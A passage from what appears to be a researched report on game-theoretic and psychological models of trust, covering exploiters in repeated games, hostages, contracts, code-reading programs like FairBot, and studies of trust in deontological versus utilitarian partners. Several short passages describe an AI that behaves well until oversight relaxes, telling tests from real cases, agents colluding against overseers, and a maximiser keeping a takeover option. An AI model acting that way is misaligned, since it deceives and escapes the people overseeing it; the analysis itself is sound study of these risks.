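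| | Against the majority | Against its own kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Newcomer who always defects | 3.67 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Newcomer who always cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

A partially moral majority does better than both defectors and unconditional cooperators, even though nobody can see its morality. A defector exploits the majority undetected but loses more from meeting other defectors than it gains. An unconditional cooperator does worse because the majority exploits it too often.

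The theorem is more about conduct than motives, because an agent that behaved the same way for another reason would do equally well. A little morality may also change nothing, since people in this game who give the moral term a weight of one quarter or less always defect. Alger and Weibull argue that some assortment is common because people deal with relatives, neighbours and those who share their religion. But sharing a religion helps only if honesty is also correlated with religion. The index is close to zero for traders who meet at random in a large market.

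### Trust as a way to save on checking

Partners in a long relationship can also judge each other by how they behave, but checking what the other has done takes time and effort. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a decision to check less.

They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings each player 1 point a round, mutual defection brings 0, and exploiting a cooperator brings 2 and takes 1 from the victim. Checking what the partner did takes a quarter of a point. A tit-for-tat player checks in every round, so two of them get 0.75 points each a round. A truster starts in the same way, but after three rounds of cooperation it checks only now and then, and it returns to tit-for-tat if it catches its partner defecting. An exploiter cooperates until the truster relaxes and then always defects. Over 50 rounds,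 their formulas give these totals:

| Chance of a check each round | Rounds of exploitation, on average | Exploiter's total against a truster | Truster's total against another truster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10 | 46 |
| 4% | 21 | 45 | 49 |
| 2% | 31 | 64 | 49 |

An exploiter among trusters does worse than they do if they check more than about one round in 29, and better if they check less. But when there are no exploiters, each truster gains by checking less. Han and colleagues fix the rate of checking in advance. If trusters could adjust it, they would have reason to check less and less during a long period without exploiters, until exploiters could return.

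Their simulations, in which players tend to copy those who do better, support this. Trusters who check in a quarter of rounds are the most common type when each check deducts no more than about 0.3 points. Unconditional defectors take over when a check deducts much more. If trusters check too rarely, exploiters can dominate. Exploiters also dominate when the stakes are a thousand times higher and the relationship lasts only about 20 rounds, because there is too little time to make up for the initial betrayal.

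*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games and to players who sometimes defect by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players start retaliating against each other after a single mistake, whereas a truster may not notice the mistake. But reducing the checks from 25 to 4 per cent of rounds lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though it raises cooperation in games where betrayal is less tempting or less harmful. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

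### Does dishonesty pay more in an honest society?

Gillen remarked that a little dishonesty is an advantage in a very honest society. This is true when trusters have stopped checking. But in the trust game with visible motives, a known payoff maximiser gets nothing as second player, however honest everyone else is.

*Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect* (Adriani and Sonderegger, 2013) shows that opportunists' advantage can be limited even when motives are hidden and strangers meet at random. The model relies on people's tendency to judge others by themselves, which Orbell and Dawes also observed. Trustworthy people expect others to be trustworthy, so they enter more deals, including many good ones that opportunists refuse.

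In one of their examples, a first player who refuses to deal keeps 22 points. One who trusts gets 80 if the second player is honest and 0 otherwise. The second player gets 40 by being honest and 50 by cheating. Trustworthy people always trust. Opportunists trust only if they also see a favourable sign, which becomes more common as more people are trustworthy. If everyone plays each role once, an opportunist's average gains and losses, compared with a trustworthy person's, are:

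| Share of trustworthy people | Gain from cheating | Loss from refusing deals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 75.5% | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 5.0 |

Trustworthy people do better than opportunists when they make up 50 per cent of the population, but worse when they make up 90 per cent, so their share settles at about 75.5 per cent. As Gillen said, cheating brings in more as honesty spreads, but the increase is slight. Opportunists gain more from becoming almost as trusting as everyone else, because they stop missing good deals. If fewer than about 42 per cent of people are trustworthy to begin with, trusting strangers goes wrong too often, and honesty dies out.

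Better contract enforcement can have a similar effect. If the law often prevents cheating, opportunists also feel safe enough to trust, and trustworthy people lose the advantage of being more willing to make deals. Adriani and Sonderegger conclude that good institutions sometimes make honest motives less common in the long run.

### When process concerns spread, persist or vanish

To compare partial visibility with assortment in Kreps's game, suppose that first players recognise the second player's motive with probability q, and otherwise know only how common honourers are. When more than a third of people are honourers, first players trust everyone except those they recognise as payoff maximisers. An honourer then gets $10 and a payoff maximiser gets $15(1 − q) on average, so honourers earn more if q is above one third. When fewer than a third are honourers, first players trust only those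 they recognise as honourers. An honourer then gets $10q on average and a payoff maximiser gets nothing, so honourers earn more at any q above zero.

Assortment, the tendency of agents to meet others like themselves, matters when nobody can recognise motives. A first player who trusts gains $10 if the second player is an honourer but loses $5 if the second player is a payoff maximiser, a difference of $15. A second player gets $5 more by betraying trust than by honouring it. If everyone trusts, honourers earn more than payoff maximisers when the index of assortativity is greater than 5/15, or one third.

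| Conditions in Kreps's game | What happens to the preference for honouring trust |
|---|---|
| Partners recognise motives more than a third of the time | It spreads to everyone |
| Partners recognise motives less than a third of the time | It persists in about a third of the population |
| Motives are hidden, but the index of assortativity is above one third | It spreads, as long as people trust |
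| Motives are hidden and people meet at random | It falls to a third, then vanishes if anyone still trusts by mistake |

The more betrayal brings, the more reliably partners must recognise each other's motives. If it brought $100 instead of $15, honouring trust would spread to everyone only if partners recognised motives more than 90 per cent of the time. Recognition must also take little effort. Otherwise a mix of agents who honour trust and agents who betray it is more likely, as in Frank's model.

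The models also assume that competition continues and that no agent becomes strong enough to end it. These assumptions may not hold for very capable AI systems competing for power.

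## Can a maximiser gain the same trust by pretending, binding itself or changing itself?

A maximiser that loses partners because they recognise its motives could imitate a rule-keeper, give its partners a guarantee of its conduct, or acquire scruples of its own. If any of these earned it as much trust as a rule-keeper gets, for no greater sacrifice, the maximiser would be at no disadvantage.

### What an imitator gains and risks

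A maximiser that always behaved like a rule-keeper would be just as good a partner, but it would give up everything a rule-keeper gives up. An imitator gains more than a real rule-keeper only if it sometimes breaks the rules, betraying partners when it expects to get away with it or when the gain is so large that losing them doesn't matter.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Integrity for consequentialists* that secret betrayals are riskier than they look. Suppose Bob gains 5 points whenever he cheats Alice. If she notices half the time, a penalty of more than 10 points for each discovery will deter him. If she notices only one time in twenty, the penalty has to be more than 100. Christiano thinks people do react more strongly to well-hidden cheating, because they consider it better evidence of someone's real character. Alice also has fewer chances to see how Bob behaves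 when he is unlikely to be caught, so she learns more from each one. Bob can still profit if he is certain nobody will ever find out, but he can rarely be certain. His manner may have given him away beforehand, or people may know how others like him have behaved.

Very profitable betrayals are a greater danger to partners, because an agent's good conduct on ordinary occasions doesn't show whether it would betray them for a fortune. Suppose an opportunity for such a betrayal comes up once in 1,000 dealings on average, and an imitator always takes it. There is an 82 per cent chance that no such opportunity will come up in 200 dealings. A partner who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the agent was an imitator should still see an 8.3 per cent chance after 200 flawless dealings. Sobel's hidden enemy relies on the same lack of evidence.

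Partners could try to stage such occasions. But as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, someone who has only seen how a program behaves on a set of test inputs can't rule out that it behaves differently on all others. Testing deters opportunism only if the program can't tell tests from real cases, and it is hard to fake large stakes convincingly.

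Even if a maximiser can't tell fake offers from real ones, the fakes may not deter it from accepting. In the first envelope game, Evan's custom was worth 10 points to Dora, and selling his goods at a high price brought her 40. Suppose that Evan sends bogus buyers who offer the high price, and takes his goods away if she accepts. She will still accept high-price offers unless at least three-quarters of them are bogus, because otherwise accepting brings her more than 10 points on average.

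The imitator also has to control its expression and hide its calculations, which a rule-keeper needn't do. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling notes a more general handicap, which is that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one. An honest person can ask a doctor to confirm their state of health, or show audited accounts, while a liar may have nothing as convincing. Schelling advises anyone who wants others to believe a false claim to make it true.

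### Deposits and contracts

Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. He bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he really won't pay it.

The seller has to see the bet, and the buyer must be unable to cancel it. Even then, the seller may be able to pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, since they win nothing from the bet if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests that the buyer could make such a deal harder by betting with many people.

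Schelling's buyer binds himself to get a better price, but people can also bind themselves to earn trust. They can put down a deposit that they lose if they betray the other player, like the $6 one described earlier for Kreps's game. Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) calls such a deposit a "hostage". A selfish second player will offer one voluntarily, because being trusted brings $10 and being refused brings nothing. If the forfeited deposit goes to the first player, any amount over $5 also makes up for that player's loss from betrayal.

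Things other than money can serve as hostages. Raub describes an employer who will lose a large investment in training if a new employee soon leaves for another firm. If the employee buys a house near the office, leaving becomes more expensive. The purchase is also evidence that the employee plans to stay, since someone who expected an offer from a distant firm would be less likely to buy.

In both cases, partners need to verify how much the agent would lose by betraying them, that it really would lose it, and how much it could gain. They don't need to know its motives. But a deposit has to exceed the most the agent could gain by betrayal, not just the usual gain. Suppose that betrayal in Kreps's game usually brings an extra $5 but may occasionally bring an extra $500, and that tying up money costs 3 per cent of the amount per deal. A $6 deposit then costs 18 cents, but a $501 deposit costs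 $15.03, more than the $10 that the deal brings. A maximiser would do better to forgo the deal or find a partner who will accept the risk, while a trusted rule-keeper can make the deal without a deposit and get the full $10.

A contract avoids tying up money, because a court can impose the penalty afterwards. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each side binds itself on condition that the other does. Contracts work for acts that both sides can describe in advance and a court can verify later. The supplier in the earlier example can sue the charity director over an unpaid bill, but would find it much harder to prove that the director had quietly passed its prices to a competitor. The court must also be able to make the loser pay, which may be impossible if the betrayal was to seize control of the state.

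*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises models in which agents who propose agreements can drive out partners who agree and then cheat, if the agreed compensation is large enough. Someone also has to make the cheats pay it.

### Promises that everyone hears

Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, ask whether promises can work when nobody can enforce compensation. In their model, 100 players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner b points. Before they play, both can publicly promise to cooperate, and each loses c points by doing so. The promise counts only if both make it. Everyone else watches, and players who keep a promise gain a good reputation while players who break one get a bad reputation. Nobody judges what players do when they have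 promised nothing.

The most successful strategy, at moderate values of b, is to promise only to partners with a good reputation, cooperate after a mutual promise, and otherwise defect. Suppose b is 5.5 and c is 1. Two players who follow this strategy and trust each other get 5.5 − 1 − 1 = 3.5 points each. A faker who promises and then defects gets 4.5, and the victim loses 2. But afterwards only observers who misread what happened still trust the faker. If one in a hundred misreads it, the faker averages about 0.04 points per meeting with players who check reputations, while those players average about 3.4 with each other.

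In the simulations, which began with nobody promising or cooperating, cooperation generally became common when b was greater than 1 + c. Promises help because they show observers which acts to judge. A player can refuse to make a promise to a known cheat without losing reputation, whereas a simpler system that counts every refusal to cooperate as bad would penalise that player for refusing to help.

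Fakers never disappear entirely. When b is very high, players who promise to everyone start to do better than those who check reputations, because checkers sometimes refuse honest partners by mistake. Fakers then exploit the players who don't check, and cooperation declines somewhat.

This system works only if everyone knows that a promise was made and most people see correctly whether the players kept it. Nobody needs to know the players' motives. A maximiser that expects many more dealings can therefore earn as much trust as a rule-keeper. But it keeps its promises only for the sake of those dealings, so they offer no protection when a single betrayal would gain it more than all of them.

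### Programs that read each other

People usually find out whether someone will keep a promise only when the time comes. If computer programs made the decisions, partners could check in advance by reading the code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two people who each write a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other before it moves. Both people submit this one:

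*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so both cooperate and each owner gets 3 points. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects and the owner who switched gets 1 point at most, so neither can gain by switching, even though both care only about points and will never meet again. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. The folk theorem establishes roughly the same result for patient players in repeated games, but here the game is played only once.

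The method is fragile because each side has to verify that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the two programs' code matches exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that would defect against a copy of itself with one harmless comment added.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues therefore designed programs that base their choice on what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

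When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This looks like the circle that trapped Ada and Ben, but here it has a definite solution:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone, so the programs can prove that P is true if it is provable.
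4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, is that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists, the programs find it, and both cooperate.

The same logic can lead to mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it will defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

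FairBot gets only 3 points from a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test: it cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The points each program gets, with the payoffs used earlier, are:

| | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
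|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching program** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot is honest only with programs that would punish dishonesty, which is how critics thought a self-interested version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser would behave.

These programs don't have to match, and Critch and colleagues show they can even be in different programming languages. But each side still has to see the other's true code and be able to prove things about it. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and warn that the proofs might take impractically long to find. Critch and colleagues also have human institutions in mind, such as companies that read each other's bylaws, but they assume that each institution can fully see how the other actually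 operates, which published bylaws may not reveal.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading code adds nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. The only stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is then mutual defection, provided neither player randomises. In their experiments, cooperation increased as programs could learn more about each other. They also warn that AI agents that can read each other might cooperate against the people overseeing them.

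Language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code, without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right in 88 per cent of cases when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and in 84 per cent when they had scrambled every name. If agents judged strangers' dispositions with 88 per cent accuracy, constrained agents would do better than unconstrained ones in Gauthier's model if half of all agents were constrained, but not if only a tenth were. Newer models can probably read code better, but they can also write more deceptive code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents to deceive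 opponents through their code, those agents did not score substantially more than their opponents.

### Parfit on acquiring a disposition

A person can't show anyone their code, but may be able to become someone whose word others believe. Parfit discusses this possibility in *Reasons and Persons*, where he imagines that his car breaks down at night in a desert. The only other driver for miles would take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only when he gets there. Parfit supposes that he cares only about himself and can't lie convincingly. Once home he would gain nothing by paying, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can see this too, and leaves him there.

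He would have been better off as a man who keeps promises even at his own expense. The theory that each person should do whatever is best for themselves therefore implies that he should become such a man, if he can. The same theory implies that he acts irrationally when he later pays the driver. Parfit sees no contradiction, because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are separate choices.

Parfit makes the same argument about consequentialism. In his example, Clare loves her child, so she gives the child a benefit instead of giving a stranger a much greater one. Consequentialism implies that she acted wrongly. But it may also imply that she should not stop loving her child, because the world would be worse if parents loved their children no more than they love strangers. He adds that consequentialism might even require people to stop believing in it, if that had the best results, and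 that this would not show it to be false.

A maximiser can therefore approve of its own conversion. Parfit's argument doesn't show that conversion is possible, or that the driver would notice it.

### Choosing as if everyone would know

Christiano proposes changing how one makes decisions, which doesn't require changing one's values. He aspires to choose the action with the best consequences, but when he considers an action, he pretends that choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

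Suppose that Nina promises to check a colleague's grant application on Friday. In return he teaches her classes for a week, which is worth $800 to her. On Thursday, after he has taught them, someone offers her $500 for a day's work on Friday. She counts the harm to her colleague as $200 and expects $100 of damage to her reputation:

| | Value of breaking the promise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | 500 − 200 − 100 = +$200 |
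| Christiano's rule | 500 − 200 − 100 − 800 = −$600 |

The extra $800 is what she would have lost if her colleague had known all along that she would break her promise for $500, because he wouldn't have taught her classes. The full loss is probably larger, since she has to imagine that everyone else knows it too.

The rule allows some exceptions. If Nina has to take her child to hospital, she can break the promise at no extra cost, because her colleague would have agreed to the exchange even if he had known she would do so. An offer of $5,000 would also outweigh the $800. Christiano says he treats promises as one consideration among others, so the rule is not a side constraint.

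Christiano thinks Nina should count a loss that can no longer happen because people's opinions of her depend on her record, how people like her behave, her manner and what they can work out about how she decides. Being someone who keeps promises affects most of these, and he thinks that pretending everyone knows what she will do gives roughly the right total for these effects. His argument relies partly on updateless decision theory, under which an agent acts on the policy that would have been best before it learned what others had done. Gillen suggested this kind of decision theory as an alternative to process concerns. In Kreps's game, a second player who follows Christiano's rule honours trust even in a single unobserved dealing, because it compares the $10 it gets for doing so with the $0 it would have got if the first player had foreseen betrayal.

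A commenter under Christiano's essay objected that an ideal utilitarian's ordinary calculation would include all effects on other people's trust. Christiano replied that an ideal utilitarian should try to stop being one as soon as possible, and mentioned Parfit's desert case. Once the driver has brought Parfit home, a calculation that includes every remaining effect may still favour not paying the driver.

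A more serious difficulty, which Hoffman raises in *Taking integrity literally*, is that the people whose opinions one imagines may be hostile. Someone who hid Anne Frank's family would have had neighbours who wanted to know that everyone around them was loyal to the Nazis. Christiano suggested that the person need only imagine revealing that they would act subversively if they strongly disagreed with those in power. Hoffman answers that such a regime punishes independent judgement itself, so someone following the rule would still yield to pressure. Christiano's rule therefore needs some principle about whose trust is worth having.

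### The two surgeons

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two equally skilled surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for their organs, because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob wouldn't either, because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great and a scandal would damage both him and the reputation of consequentialism. Most people would presumably prefer Andrew, because Bob might kill a patient if he concluded, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would find out.

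Bob could save more lives, or earn more money for good causes, if more patients chose him, so the essay concludes that he should try to acquire a real aversion to murder while remaining a consequentialist about other things. If he adopted Christiano's rule purely for its results, patients might still worry that he would one day find an argument for an exception. The essay therefore recommends either a side constraint or valuing integrity for its own sake. Christiano himself moved in this direction. Six years after writing his own essay, he still broadly endorsed it but no longer thought that moral principles needed to be justified by their consequences.

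The commenters under the two-surgeons essay raised several objections:

- **Bob may be unable to change.** One commenter compared his position to that of someone who accepts Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet. Seeing that a belief would be useful is not enough to make you hold it. The essay suggests only that Bob stop overriding his ordinary moral intuitions.
- **He may be unable to prove that he has changed.** Real anger at a lie might be some evidence of a real aversion to lying. But another commenter pointed out that a consequentialist can be sincerely outraged by the harm a murder would do, so Bob might have looked much the same before.
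- **He could pretend.** The essay's answer, like Gauthier's, is that people can partly see each other's motives. This is plausible for friends and colleagues, but patients may know a surgeon only from a short consultation.

Bob might also reverse the change. The essay accepts that the change must be almost irrevocable, or at least that he could undo it only in exceptional circumstances. If he keeps his old values and merely adds a habit, he will have reason to drop the habit once the patient is under anaesthetic, because by then he has gained the patient's trust. But if he comes to abhor murder, he will want to keep that feeling, since losing it would make him more likely to murder someone.

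Some maximisers will also decide that changing is not worthwhile. Suppose one gets 2 points a round from wary partners and would get 3 from trusting ones if it changed. If it doesn't change, it has a 1 per cent chance of a takeover that would bring it 1,000 points a round. It then averages about 12 points a round, so it will refuse to acquire a scruple that rules out the takeover. Bob, by contrast, gives up very little by coming to abhor murder, because he would almost never have a good opportunity to commit one. The agents most dangerous to their partners therefore have the least reason to change, unless their partners can refuse to deal with them until they do.

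### Whether a successful maximiser is still one

A maximiser that imitates a rule-keeper, pays a deposit or signs a contract still ranks its actions only by their results, and will betray its partners if the gain ever exceeds the penalty. Binding itself can earn it as much trust as a rule-keeper gets, but only where its partners can verify that the penalty exceeds any gain from betrayal.

Someone who follows Christiano's rule is harder to classify, because they may not value honesty for its own sake but still count losses that their choice can no longer cause. A second player who passes up the extra $5 in an unobserved, one-off trust game is not strictly a maximiser, because they are not choosing the action with the best expected effect on their goal.

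If Bob really comes to abhor murder, he is no longer a maximiser with respect to murder. He acquired the aversion for its results, but it no longer depends on them. Similarly, a shopkeeper whose parents taught her honesty because it was good for business may be just as honest as anyone else. Bob's success therefore supports faul_sname's prediction that agents who need partners will come under pressure to have process concerns.

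The owner of a FairBot is still a maximiser, but the program that acts for them follows a rule. Their partners are safe only as long as the owner can't replace the program after the partners have read it.

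## Do people in fact prefer partners who keep to rules?

Gauthier, Frank and faul_sname all assume that people would rather deal with a rule-keeper than with a maximiser if they could tell them apart. Psychologists have tested this by telling people how a stranger answered a moral dilemma and then letting them decide how much money to trust the stranger with.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, started with the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Adam is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger, and he can save the five only by pushing the stranger off to stop the trolley with his body. American participants, recruited online, read one person's view that Adam should push, because saving five lives is better than saving one, and another's view that he should not, because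 killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Psychologists call the first view utilitarian or consequentialist and the second deontological. Here, people who accept the killing are "sacrificers" and people who reject it are "refusers".

The 195 participants in the opening experiment rated the refuser as much more trustworthy than the sacrificer. The gap was 1.07 standard deviations (d = 1.07), and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 large. Another 219 people said how much of 30 cents they would send to each person in a trust game. They would have sent 63 per cent to the refuser and 40 per cent to the sacrificer, and 80 per cent would rather have played with the refuser.

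Because participants who see both answers may guess what the experimenters hope to find, each of the 144 people in a further experiment dealt with only one partner. They played for real money, and sent refusers 59 per cent of the 30 cents and sacrificers 40 per cent (d = 0.46).

Bostyn and Roets repeated this work in 2017, and an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists their attempt as successful. But the effect on money has been smaller in larger samples. When Everett and colleagues reran the real-money experiment as part of a study of 740 people, the gap fell to d = 0.31.

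### Which refusals earn trust

To test whether people distrust sacrificers simply because pushing someone off a bridge is violent, Everett and colleagues used a version in which Adam flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the stranger. The 101 participants sent 67 per cent to refusers and 56 per cent to sacrificers, a smaller gap than in the bridge version.

The preference disappeared when the death was a side effect. In the best-known trolley case, Adam can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. Diverting it would save the five even if the one worker weren't there. Most participants would divert the trolley themselves, and they sent about as much money to people who agreed as to people who didn't. Everett and colleagues conclude that people distrust those who would use someone merely as a means.

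In another dilemma, a soldier is caught in a trap deep in enemy territory. The enemy will torture him to death if his leader leaves him, and he begs not to be left. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong will say the leader must not kill him. But 145 participants sent only 51 per cent of their money to people who said this, and 64 per cent to people who thought the leader should kill him.

The soldier's plea was a little ambiguous, so in a follow-up with 454 people he asked outright either to be killed or to be spared. Participants sent more to partners whose answer matched the soldier's wishes. When the answer matched, they didn't much care whether the partner justified it by the soldier's wishes, a rule against killing or the reduction of suffering.

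Participants therefore did not simply trust whoever held the strictest rule. They seem to have wanted a partner who would respect the person affected, which is a concern about process but not a side constraint against killing. A maximiser was at no disadvantage here when its reasoning led to what the soldier wanted, just as Ben had no reason to mind Ada's calculations while they shared a goal.

### Harming for the greater good and helping strangers

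Utilitarians accept some harmful means. They also count everyone's welfare equally, so they may help several strangers instead of one relative. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) tested these two attitudes separately in four studies with 2,086 participants in total.

For harmful means they used the footbridge and a case in which Amy can identify a life-saving vaccine only by a deadly test on her lab assistants. For impartiality they asked, for example, whether Amy should spend $500 on repairing her grandson's car or on polio vaccinations in poor countries. The money and the ratings below come from a study of 953 people, and the prisoner's dilemma from a study of 485:

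| | Rejects the killing | Accepts the killing | Puts family first | Puts strangers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents sent in a trust game, out of 30 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Players who cooperated with this person | 73% | 57% | 71–72% | 71–72% |
| Rating as a friend (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Rating as a political leader (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Sacrificers did worse on every measure, while people who put strangers first lost nothing in the games. Participants in this study thought that someone who put strangers first would make a worse friend but a better political leader. They sent sacrificers only 14 per cent less money than refusers, and the difference came entirely from the vaccine case. In the footbridge case, they sent both similar amounts. Everett and colleagues suspect that people who often take part in online studies have seen that dilemma too many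 times.

The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment had the same payoffs as the one used throughout this report. With those payoffs, a sacrificer who defects can expect 1 + 4 × 0.57 = 3.28 points, while a refuser who cooperates can expect 3 × 0.73 = 2.19. In a single game, sacrificers therefore lost less through distrust than they could gain by defecting. A sacrificer who always defects would do worse than a refuser who always cooperates only if other players cooperated with sacrificers less than 30 per cent of the time. Partner choice could make a bigger difference, since 68 per cent of participants would rather have played with the refuser.

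A single answer was also enough to make someone look calculating, but only if it endorsed a harm. In a study of 456 people, participants rated how far strategic motives had influenced each answer to the vaccine case. On a scale from 1 to 7, sacrificers scored 5.4 and refusers 2.4, a very large difference (d = 2.04). In the family case, the two answers seemed about equally strategic, and participants thought the person who put strangers first was more altruistic.

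The same split appeared among political leaders. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), by Everett, Colombatto and their colleagues, reports an experiment run in late 2020 with 23,929 people in 22 countries. Each participant read a leader's opinion on a question about COVID-19. Some questions were about sacrificing some people's interests or rights for the greater good, such as whether young patients should get scarce ventilators before old ones. Others were about impartiality, such as whether a country should send its medicines wherever they would do the most good or treat its own citizens first.

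On a seven-point trust scale, leaders who accepted the sacrifice scored 3.35 and those who rejected it scored 4.95. Impartial leaders scored 4.51, and those who put their own citizens first scored 3.98.

Participants also voted on who should control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of it. After adjusting for voters' own views, the researchers estimated that a participant had a 21 per cent chance of voting for the utilitarian candidate in the sacrifice cases and a 50 per cent chance in the impartiality cases. The votes are weaker evidence than the ratings because the researchers excluded nearly half the participants for misunderstanding the voting task, and because a second planned analysis put the figures at 30 and 49 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

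These results support faul_sname on one important point. Strangers and voters seem to object to an agent's willingness to use harmful means, not to the breadth of its goal. The charity director can say that all lives count equally and still be an acceptable business partner, though perhaps not a preferred spouse. The supplier would worry, however, on hearing that the director would sacrifice one person for the sake of others.

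### Do people want a partner they can predict?

People may prefer rule-keepers only because they are easier to predict. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a published conversation with Molly Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that you can't trust him if he takes a consequentialist position, because in some circumstances he might decide to break the rule when dealing with you. He asks whether people are drawn to deontology itself or just to trustworthiness. Crockett replies that we can't get inside other people's heads, so we infer how trustworthy they are from the judgements they make.

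Rule-based thinkers may really be more consistent. Ch'ng studied people playing two games, one in which they could contribute to a common fund and one in which they could lie about a die roll. People with consequentialist leanings varied more in their decisions, while those with deontological leanings behaved consistently whether they played once or repeatedly.

But predictability alone can't easily explain how participants judged the trapped soldier case. The easiest partner to predict is someone who says that killing is wrong whatever happens, and participants trusted that partner less than one who would grant the soldier's plea. Someone who says that Amy should give the $500 to charity rather than to her grandson will predictably say the same next time, yet participants thought such a person would make a worse friend. They probably wanted to know that the partner would treat them well,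 and predictability is necessary but not sufficient for that. Someone who reliably does what you ask in an emergency is predictable in the way that matters to you, even if a stranger could not guess what they will do.

The envelope game predicts, more specifically, that people will trust those who do the right thing without stopping to calculate. In a partial test of this, Everett and colleagues (2016) told 292 participants what a partner had decided in the footbridge dilemma and whether the decision had been very easy or very difficult. If people dislike calculation, they should trust a partner who found it easy to refuse more than one who found it difficult. The average trust ratings were higher for partners who refused easily, but the difference was small (d = 0.25) and may have been due to chance.

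Difficulty had the opposite effect for sacrificers. Participants judged those who had struggled with the choice to be more moral than those who had found it easy (d = 0.55), but did not send them significantly more money. Hesitation can therefore count against someone who keeps a promise, because they may have been tempted to break it, but in favor of someone who does harm, because they at least seem to have a conscience.

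### Do people just trust those who agree with them?

Most people would not push the stranger off the footbridge. If people only trust those who share their opinion, they will trust refusers more on average, and so will appear to value rules. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, argue that earlier researchers dismissed this explanation too soon.

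In their dilemma, a doctor at a military hospital can save several patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room where it will harm one soldier. They wrote 32 versions, varying such things as whether the gas was lethal and how many patients were in danger. Each participant played one trust game with an unknown partner and eight with partners whose answers they knew, and could send up to 10 credits each time. The main analysis covered 930 people. (It excluded another 470, mostly because of a comprehension question that was probably confusing, but including them made little difference.)

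Participants who would vent the gas sent about 2.7 more credits to partners who would also vent it than to partners who would not. Participants who would not vent it sent about 1.5 more credits to partners who also refused. Since most participants favoured venting the gas, partners who would vent it received more trust overall, the reverse of the footbridge result.

Changing the details of the dilemma had much less effect. The number of patients mattered most among these details. Participants who would vent the gas favoured sacrificers by 2.9 credits when many patients were in danger and by 2.4 when few were. Whether the soldier was harmed as a means or as a side effect made no detectable difference, although Everett and colleagues had put great weight on this distinction. But the test was rather weak. In the version where the doctor uses the soldier as a means, the alarm gets the soldier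 to switch on the ventilation himself, not knowing that it will fill his room with gas. This is less blatant than stopping a trolley with someone's body.

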